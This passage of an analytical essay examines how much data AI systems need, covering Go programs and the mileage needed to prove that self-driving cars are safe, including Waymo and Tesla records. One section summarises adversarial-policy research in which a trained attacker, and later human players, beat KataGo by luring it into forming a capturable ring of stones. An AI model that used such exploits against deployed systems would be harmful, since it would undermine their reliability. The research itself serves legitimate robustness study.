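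The network gets better at estimating the winner by training on many games, even if the play is somewhat weaker, but it gets better at choosing moves by training on deep searches, which leave less computation for playing games. AlphaGo Zero searched every move equally deeply, so it produced fewer games. KataGo resolves this conflict by varying the search. It plays most moves quickly to finish more games, and learns its move choices only from the moves it searched deeply.

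Pascutto's 1,700 years, if treated as a requirement for superhuman Go, was bypassed. The time did fall by a factor of well over 100, but because of better methods, faster graphics cards and a more modest target, not because of an arithmetic error. Wu mentions that several people had used KataGo's code to go from random play to strong amateur level in days on a single GPU.

KataGo's own total has since become a poor guide to how many games Go requires. Volunteers took over its training in November 2020, and by April 2026 the project had collected 93.4 million further games from 1,385 people. Treating that total as the requirement would overestimate it by a factor of more than 20. Better methods are also still getting more out of existing games. An outside contributor trained the strongest network with a reliable rating on the project's site in April 2026, mostly on KataGo's public games and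 using a different procedure for adjusting the network.

### As many games as a person plays

A forecast can also fix the amount of data at the human level and estimate when a machine will need no more than that. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months after Lee's defeat. They asked when a program would beat the best human Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. As a guide, the question gave estimates of 100 million games that AlphaGo had played against itself and 50,000 that Lee had played in his life. The median answer from the 42 respondents was 17.6 years, or around the start of 2034.

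The hundred million games was a guess, and it soon looked far too high for what a machine needed. The next year, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, after playing only 4.9 million games, about a twentieth as many. That is still 98 times Lee's 50,000, and KataGo's 4.2 million is 84 times.

The 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey repeated the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks that respondents in the 2023 round expected to take more than ten years. Go is not among them, so the median forecast was 2033 or earlier. The expected wait had fallen from 17.6 years in 2016 to at most ten, but seven years had passed, so the forecast date may have moved by only a few months. The question still cited AlphaGo's hundred million games, six years after AlphaGo Zero. The 2016 respondents may have been too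 cautious about Go, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that they also expected machines to master poker and Atari games later than machines actually did.

No published system appears to have met the milestone by late 2026. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for efficient self-play, and KataGo was not close to meeting the milestone. The milestone may still be feasible, because the 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Self-play games are easy to generate, so a laboratory has little practical reason to limit itself to 50,000.

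It is also unclear what counts as training on a game. At 1,600 simulations a move, a 200-move game involves about 320,000 simulations. The question sets no limit on these, so a program could run enormous searches in each of 50,000 games and still qualify. I don't expect larger searches alone to be enough for superhuman play, because Wu found that learning to estimate the winner depends heavily on the number of finished games. The human comparison is just as unclear, because professionals also learn from teachers and from other people's games.

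Human beginners learn some things faster. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every move, and whether the group escapes depends on stones far away. Beginners understand ladders after a few examples, but ELF OpenGo improved at them slowly and never fully mastered them. Tian and colleagues suspected that its type of network was poorly suited to ladders and memorised particular cases instead. Wu avoided much of the problem by using ordinary code to detect ladders and pass the result to KataGo's network. This is a reasonable way to save data, but some of the knowledge then came from a programmer rather than from games.

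### Ratings that rise without better play

The date when machines became superhuman at Go is less certain than it appears from the match scores. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017, the year AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence, so Grace added an indirect argument. The version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half. This is plausible, but it assumes that skill is a single number, so that results against one opponent predict results against another.

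Self-play ratings depend on the same assumption, and they can rise much faster than playing strength. In the 2018 forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a Go player posting as chut asked why Leela Zero had a rating near 12,000 when AlphaGo Master's was about 4,700. Part of the answer was that Leela Zero's scale started from zero at random play. The rest was inflation, which other members measured using an ELF OpenGo network that never changed. That network's rating on Leela Zero's scale rose from 11,198 on 4 May to 12,382 on 25 August. Taken literally, the 1,184-point gain means the network would beat an identical copy of itself about 99.9% of the time.

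The inflation came largely from how Leela Zero chose its networks. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 55% of 400 test games. One forum member calculated that a network of equal strength has about a 1 in 39 chance of doing that by luck, and gains 36 points when it does. Because the project tested many candidates, these lucky gains accumulated. Another member, Uberdude, compared Leela Zero's rating with that of the ELF network, which did not change, between early May and late July. Leela Zero gained 1,114 points and the ELF network gained 882, so he estimated that Leela Zero had really improved by about 232 points, which means its rating rose about five times too fast.

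Ratings also become inflated, according to Tian and colleagues, because a program's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against older versions. They found this in a stretch of ELF OpenGo's training, when comparing many versions with one another showed the program getting weaker but its self-play rating did not. For this reason, KataGo's project now tests its networks against a variety of others, though it warns that its ratings may still be mildly inflated.

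A forecaster who plotted self-play ratings against games played and extended the line to a champion's rating would therefore set the data-volume threshold too low. When self-play inflates rating gains fivefold, a program that seems to have closed a 1,000-point gap has closed only about 200 points of it.

### Beating KataGo with a ring of stones

Even a fair rating is an average over opponents, so it may not predict results against a particular one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker is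 otherwise bad at Go and loses to human amateurs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. After this training, the original attacker lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reported the same pattern against two later versions.

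| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | no search | 100% |
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players when searching 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The attackers in the later rows had different training, so those rows don't form a trend, but they do show that the repairs made the attack harder without removing the weakness.

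People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

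More self-play of the usual kind had not fixed the problem. The 2022 version of KataGo still had the weakness, despite having used about 30 times as much computation as the version in Wu's paper. Self-play mostly produces positions that the program would choose to enter, so a program that never builds this trap gets little practice at escaping it. Changing which games KataGo played partly fixed the problem.

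A defender of the 2017 date can reply that such positions do not arise in normal play, and the record supports this. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The professionals who lost 20 games to ELF OpenGo had good reason to look for a way to win, and did not find one. For someone who wants to analyse a game or practise against a strong opponent, KataGo is superhuman, and a weakness that never comes up does not make it less useful.

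The reply is much weaker for the survey's milestone, which was to defeat the best players, because a player chooses which positions to aim for. Once the attack was public, "normal play" against KataGo could include it. Whether KataGo counts as superhuman now depends on whether its opponent has agreed not to use an attack that an amateur can learn. A human champion would probably not fall for the same attack in nine games out of ten.

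## Self-driving cars: the miles needed to prove safety

A Go program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a self-driving car's worst failures kill people. These failures are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to prove its safety, not how many it would need to learn to drive. Their totals for deaths run from 275 million miles to hundreds of billions.

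In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a death. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would average one death over about 70 times that distance, so Google's record was almost no evidence of whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

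### Three totals from one death rate

The smallest total assumes that nobody dies. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as p, n has to be large enough that a car with exactly that death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this gives 275 million miles. For rare events the formula is very close to 3/p, or three times the average distance between deaths.

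Kalra and Paddock called 275 million miles a lower bound, because real cars have failures. By their formula for imperfect records, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Measuring the death rate with some precision is more demanding. If x people die, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √x deaths, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

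The largest of the three totals is for showing that a car is better than human drivers. Here H is the human death rate and λ is the car's:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles, over which it would kill about 99 people and human drivers would kill about 124. Without the 0.842, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but the test then has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. For a car with 5% fewer deaths, the full formula gives 215 billion miles.

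| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so proving safety on injuries takes about one-seventieth as many miles. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate, but a fleet that does injure people would need to drive far more.

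### How Toyota turned a proof requirement into a target

In September of the same year, Toyota (2016) used one of these totals when it announced a partnership with Microsoft in the World Rally Championship. Toyota said that developing a fully autonomous car safely would take an estimated 14.2 billion kilometres of testing, including simulation, and that Microsoft would help it accumulate that distance. A footnote cited the RAND study.

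Toyota's figure is Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles, converted to kilometres. Toyota correctly described it in a footnote as the testing needed to establish a failure rate to a particular precision, but presented it in the main text as a requirement for building the car. A fleet could drive all 8.8 billion miles, kill 96 people and show only that it was about as dangerous as human drivers. A safer car would need more miles to reach the same precision, because deaths would accumulate more slowly. At half the human death rate, it would need 17.6 billion.

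Adding simulation changed the figure again. Kalra and Paddock's formulas apply to real driving, where the dangers come from actual traffic. In a simulator, programmers decide how often a child runs into the road, so simulated miles cannot simply count towards the same total. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as a different kind of evidence to supplement road tests. Toyota took its target from their report, although they had rejected the idea of such a target. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", at least before release, and called for pilot studies and for regulations that change as evidence comes in.

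### Objections to the arithmetic

*Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) reports different totals from two other companies. The driver-assistance company Mobileye arrived at 30 billion miles to show a 99.9% improvement on human drivers, and Volvo at 5 billion to show a 50% improvement. RAND's formula gives only about 1.1 billion for 50%, so Volvo must have made different assumptions, perhaps including a lower human death rate. Mobileye evidently used a different standard of proof as well, since RAND's no-deaths formula requires 275 billion miles to show a death rate one thousandth of the human one.

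Young objected that all three models used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters when the improvement is large. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect record needs 275 million. But the objection makes little difference to RAND's main example, which has 99 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended the approximation only for more than about 30 failures.

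Using a method suited to small counts, Young concluded that only millions of miles would be needed in California, China and the United States as a whole, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare. Still, Young's method gives about 211 million miles when applied to RAND's death rate and a record with no deaths. Most of the gap between Young's millions and RAND's billions comes from their different goals, since it takes far less driving to show that a much safer car is better than human drivers than to detect a 20% improvement.

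Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, pointed out in 2016 that RAND had counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The correction raises the figure from 275 million miles to 291 million, so it hardly matters here.

Kalra and Paddock's time estimates assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would take 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. The software researcher Derek Jones called this "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would take 14 years. But Kalra and Paddock were writing about tests before release, and a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released them. Still, the estimates in years went out of date much faster than the estimates in miles. When Waymo was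 giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety researcher Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. By September 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 a week, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

### Evidence from before the first mile

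Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist at City St George's, University of London, accepts RAND's conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence. But nobody would develop a car without other grounds for thinking it safe, such as track tests and simulations. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini described how he, Zhao and other colleagues had reworked the problem as Bayesian inference, in which new evidence updates an existing probability estimate.

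Confidence gained before any road driving can reduce the number of test miles needed. If engineers start out 80% confident that their car's death rate is below the human one, and their uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution, that confidence is equivalent to about 148 million death-free miles. They then need another 127 million to reach 95% confidence, while a sceptic who starts at 50% needs about 211 million.

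The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that the engineers and the sceptic can both reason correctly and still disagree about whether the car has passed. Strigini concedes this, writing that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence that people can justify beforehand. He and Bev Littlewood made a similar point about airliners in 1993. To claim a probability of an accident below one in a billion per hour, manufacturers had to rely almost entirely on what they believed before the test flights, because the flights were far too few to add much. Littlewood and Strigini did not find those beliefs plausible. The Bayesian approach therefore reduces the miles needed only to the extent that the earlier evidence is trustworthy, and the company selling the car usually produces most of that evidence.

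All these calculations also assume that the car stays the same. If each software update counts as a new car, the mileage count restarts with every update, and no version would reach 275 million miles before being replaced. Waymo replies that splitting its record by version would leave too little data for each one, and that researchers routinely pool data from different manufacturers' systems when studying technologies such as automatic braking. It uses separate tests to approve each release. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service so far, especially as most of the miles are recent, but it cannot show that the latest update is safe. A falling crash rate would at least suggest that updates are not making the cars worse.

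### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo has driven enough miles to test some of this. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a difference of 841 crashes. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

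Such comparisons are difficult because companies have to report even minor contact, while people often don't report crashes at all. Waymo added an allowance for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22% met that standard. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (margin of error 60% to 75%).

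The 68% and Waymo's 82% don't conflict, because the institute's figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes, the two analyses agree closely:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Insurance institute, all cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Waymo's analysis, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
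| Insurance institute, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |

In the San Francisco rows, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times the institute's. Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. The improvement is large on either benchmark.

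The institute's study used an independent method but relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report them. Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymos in these 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because crashes of all kinds fell as well. The results don't extend to other companies or to motorways, which both analyses left out.

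Waymo's rate in the institute's study fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This is some reassurance about software updates, though the 2023 figure rests on only 16 crashes. For injuries, RAND's kind of calculation has worked well. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has passed that total, and its reduction is so large that far fewer miles were enough to show it.

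### What the record shows about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By coincidence, Waymo's total is also just short of the 275 million miles that RAND's no-deaths test requires. But people have died in crashes involving its cars:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. The crash killed one person and injured seven, as NBC Bay Area reported. According to Shaban, it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
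- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, as Waymo's federal filing describes in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then struck the fallen rider, who died.
- In Dallas, an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles an hour, according to EVWire's *Waymo fatal accident Dallas pedestrian everything we know*. He hit the side of the Waymo and later died in hospital.

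Reyes Law's *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review, also counts three fatal cases. The 271.3 million miles do not include Dallas, so two deaths in two crashes belong in the calculation. Whether two is a low number depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Human rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271 million miles | Chance of two or fewer at the human rate |
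|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, whole US, 2013 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Fatal crashes, whole US, 2015 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 47% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, Waymo's areas, 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% |

The last row uses data from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. It is the fairest of the three comparisons because it counts involvement for both Waymo and human drivers. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes are on Waymo's record because its cars were involved, and a crash between two human drivers counts once for each of them. Even so, 6% just misses the usual 5% standard. The 95% range for Waymo's rate of involvement in fatal crashes runs from 96% below the human rate to about 21% above it. If the press has missed one fatal crash in the five cities, the 6% becomes 15%.

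The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to reach 95% confidence against the institute's rate, and about 578 million against RAND's. It was 15 million miles short of the lower figure and could have covered them within weeks. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimated that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to March 2026. But anyone who tries several benchmarks, or checks the total every month and stops at the first success, has more than a 5% chance of mistaking luck for a real result. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

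A defender could exclude the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe, since other people's driving caused both crashes. The human benchmark would then have to exclude blameless drivers too, which lowers the human rate and raises the miles needed to beat it. If half of the drivers in fatal crashes are blameless, the required mileage doubles.

Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes, together with its crash simulations, makes a lower death rate likely. Waymo argues that its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk or distracted driving. In its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence of the kind Strigini wants to include.

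It is harder to say how much lower. A carefully driven car can avoid causing a crash more easily than it can avoid being hit while stopped at a red light. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. If more of the remaining deaths are like the one in San Francisco, deaths will fall by less than injuries. In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That claim is now hard to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, but it is still correct for deaths.

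## Self-driving cars: Tesla's six and ten billion miles

In July 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in *Master Plan, Part Deux* that the company expected worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles (10 billion km)" (Musk, 2016). In January 2026, he posted that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" were needed for "safe unsupervised self-driving", as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*.

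The two mileages refer to different milestones. Regulators decide the first and would want evidence that the cars are safe, so the six billion miles are closer to the amount of driving needed to prove safety. Musk did not explain the number, but it is similar in size to RAND's totals. At the death rate he quoted, one per 89 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about 67 deaths in six billion miles, enough to measure its death rate to within about 24%. The ten billion miles are the amount of driving the system needs to learn from.

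Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treated the ten billion miles as a revision of the six billion. Strictly, the six billion was for worldwide approval and the ten billion for safe software, but most of the criticism still holds. The master plan expected approval to come well after the software was "far better than the average human driver". If safe software takes ten billion miles, worldwide approval must take at least as many, so six billion was too low. A defender can reply that both figures were approximate. Asked about the six billion in 2022, Musk called it "probably the right order of magnitude", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*. As an order of magnitude, it covers anything from about 2 billion to 19 billion miles, too wide a range to be much use for predicting a date.

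### Six billion miles of what?

In 2016 Musk wrote that "fleet learning" was adding just over 3 million miles a day. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had driven fewer than 178 million miles in its first nine months, less than two months' worth at that pace, so the 3 million probably included miles that people drove themselves. At a steady 3 million miles a day, the fleet would have reached six billion in January 2022, or sooner if the daily total rose as Tesla sold more cars.

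By 2022 people were instead counting miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD), software Tesla was testing that steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Tesla had passed Musk's six billion miles by the earlier count, but by July of that year its FSD test fleet had driven only about 35 million miles, or 0.6% of that figure.

The FSD total was nearly 6 billion miles by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, so it must have passed the 2016 figure soon afterwards. Worldwide approval did not follow, so the 2016 forecast was wrong. In early December 2026 Tesla was still waiting for approval in China and across the European Union, according to 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, although Musk had predicted both for February. Nine EU countries had approved FSD by the autumn, but only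 with a supervising driver.

### Past ten billion

Tesla's cars passed ten billion FSD miles in early May 2026. Electrek had projected July, but the fleet's daily mileage doubled in four months, from 14 million to about 29 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Owners still had to supervise the cars. The FSD totals for October and December below are estimates that assume daily mileage stayed at its April level.

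| Date | FSD miles, mostly with a driver watching | Unsupervised robotaxi miles | Musk's or Tesla's forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 7.3 billion | just starting | end-2025 deadline already missed |
| Early May 2026 | 10 billion | under 380,000 | customers' cars in late 2026 at the earliest |
| 21 October 2026 | about 15 billion | nearly 2 million | customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, in robotaxi zones |
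| Early December 2026 | about 16 billion | up to 10 million | software that works everywhere in 2027 |

The October forecast covered only the places where Tesla's own taxi fleet already operated, because owners would add their cars to that fleet to have them drive unsupervised (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). At the time this meant six metropolitan areas, most of them with small zones where the taxis kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways. Six weeks later Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He added that availability would depend on regulators (trend, 2026, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*).

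If ten billion miles were supposed to be enough, the forecast has been wrong so far. But Musk said they were "needed", which is false only if somebody manages with fewer. Tesla may have done that itself. Its robotaxi safety report covers the period from 22 January 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), which suggests that the first public rides without a safety monitor took place around then. At that time, the FSD total was about three-quarters of the way to ten billion miles.

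Musk could fairly answer that by safe unsupervised driving he meant more than a taxi confined to part of Austin. His claim would then apply only to cars that can drive themselves almost anywhere, which no company has yet achieved, and nobody can say whether that requires ten billion miles. Electrek also pointed out an inconsistency in Musk's statements. Only weeks before naming the figure, he had said that Tesla's cars would be driving unsupervised in Austin by the end of December, with about 7 billion miles logged.

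### How far Tesla has come

Tesla's progress in 2026 was still considerable. Its taxi service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a supervisor on board. By December 2026 it had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Some of them are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, and Tesla announced the same total after about a year and a half.

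Tesla's total may not be a count of driverless miles, though. 财闻 describes all 10 million as driverless, but Kothari could not tell whether they include supervised ones. The earlier announcements give some means of checking:

- 380,000 unsupervised miles by 22 July, in Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*
- 1 million by 3 September, in Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*
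- nearly 2 million by 21 October, in Lambert's report

*特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026) reports that the fleet was driving about 81,000 miles a day in mid-October and 230,000 a day by early December. Steady growth between those rates would add about 7 million miles, so a total near 10 million is plausible. But the second million took about seven weeks, and at 81,000 miles a day it would have taken less than two. Either the fleet grew very suddenly in October or the daily figures include supervised driving.

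Between 22 January and 18 October, Tesla's driverless taxis drove nearly 2 million miles, and Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments in them. That is encouraging, but the routes were easy, and RAND's test for matching the human injury rate requires about twice that distance, 3.9 million miles, without an injury. Electrek reported 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles of Austin robotaxi driving up to February, and estimated that this was about four times the human rate. That comparison may be too harsh, because companies have to report more than human drivers do.

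Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles driven with supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. The FSD figure measures the software and an attentive human together, and Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal data it uses for comparison. The pseudonymous critic Motorhead found in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that crashes in the federal reports had risen faster than miles driven. City driving had also grown from 36% to 42% of FSD miles, which would raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed.

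### The long tail

Musk said Tesla needed so many miles because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a car encounters. A mattress on the motorway is rare, and so is a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but a driver who covers enough miles will encounter plenty of such situations. The argument is sound but incomplete, and there is a simple way to measure how much of the tail a fleet has yet to encounter.

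The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded before:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of events seen)

Suppose that a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into kinds:

| Times a kind has appeared | Number of kinds | Number of events |
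|---|---|---|
| Once | 300 | 300 |
| Twice | 150 | 300 |
| Three times or more | 400 | 9,400 |

The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 300 / 10,000, or 3%. If we set aside one of the 10,000 events at random, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once, which is true of 300 events. The chance is almost the same for the next event on the road, which we would compare with all 10,000.

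If unusual events happen once every 10,000 miles, a new kind turns up about every 330,000 miles. One driver might go decades without encountering a new kind, but a fleet covering 29 million miles a day would at first encounter nearly 90 new kinds a day. This is the best argument for Tesla's approach, since a small fleet would take years to find what Tesla's cars encounter in a month.

How quickly the supply of new kinds runs down depends on the shape of the tail. One common model makes the frequency of the kth most common kind proportional to 1/k^s, where a smaller s means a heavier tail. The chance of meeting a new kind then falls as a power law in the number of events, with exponent (s − 1)/s:

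| s | Exponent | Data needed to halve the chance of a new kind | Reduction from 6 billion to 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times as much | 23% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 10% |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | about 2,000 times | 5% |

None of these curves has a step at ten billion miles or anywhere else. If a car is unsafe at six billion because it keeps meeting things it has never seen, it will meet them only slightly less often at ten billion. A long tail therefore explains why the last improvements are slow, but nobody can derive a particular number from it without measuring its shape and deciding how many surprises are acceptable. Musk has published neither a measurement nor an acceptable limit. CleanTechnica wondered whether he had chosen ten billion because it sounded good.

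The estimate also depends on how finely people sort events. If a mattress and a ladder on the motorway are both "debris", the second is nothing new, but if every object is its own kind, there may always be new kinds to meet. The estimate also applies only to driving like that already recorded. Miles driven in Texas are little help in estimating how often a car will meet something new on an icy road in Finland, yet "everywhere on Earth" includes both.

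New situations are not always dangerous, either. Electrek observed that the best human drivers have not encountered every possible scenario but still cope with a wide range of them. A car that slows down and keeps its distance when it doesn't recognise something can handle many kinds of event it has never seen. Mileage doesn't measure how well a system generalises, which matters at least as much as how many kinds of event it has met.

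### Miles driven and miles learned from

Musk spoke of miles of training data, but Tesla's counter shows miles driven with FSD switched on. Ten billion miles at 30 miles an hour is more than 300 million hours of driving, filmed by several cameras. Most of the footage shows a car staying in its lane, and a network that has already learned to do that gains almost nothing from another million hours. A sensible developer keeps the rare and difficult moments and discards most of the rest, so only a tiny fraction of the total could be improving the software.

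The counter also leaves out useful data. A car can record how its owner drives when FSD is off, and training a network by imitation requires examples of good human driving. Supervised miles are also a skewed sample, because a nervous driver turns FSD off before a confusing junction or in heavy snow, when the data would be most valuable. AlphaGo's successors had a similar problem with self-play, since they rarely practised the positions they avoided.

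The ten-billion-mile total gives equal weight to miles driven on several generations of software. CleanTechnica asked whether the constant failures of earlier versions belong in it. Some probably do, because engineers can learn what to fix from moments when the driver had to take over. But they learn little from a mile in which an old version made a mistake that the current one no longer makes.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work for about five years until 2022, described progress in self-driving in terms of reliability rather than miles. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. The second is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each takes about as much work as the one before. By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines while he was there.

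Musk said something similar about Nvidia's self-driving programme: getting to 99% is easy, but solving the long tail after that is "super hard". He didn't say what the 99% measured. Tesla says American drivers go 660,000 miles between major collisions. If 99% means one serious failure every 100 miles, matching those drivers takes nearly four more nines. If it means that 99% of ten-mile trips have no serious failure, the car fails once every 1,000 miles and needs nearly three more. The two readings differ by one nine, which by Karpathy's account is a whole round of work.

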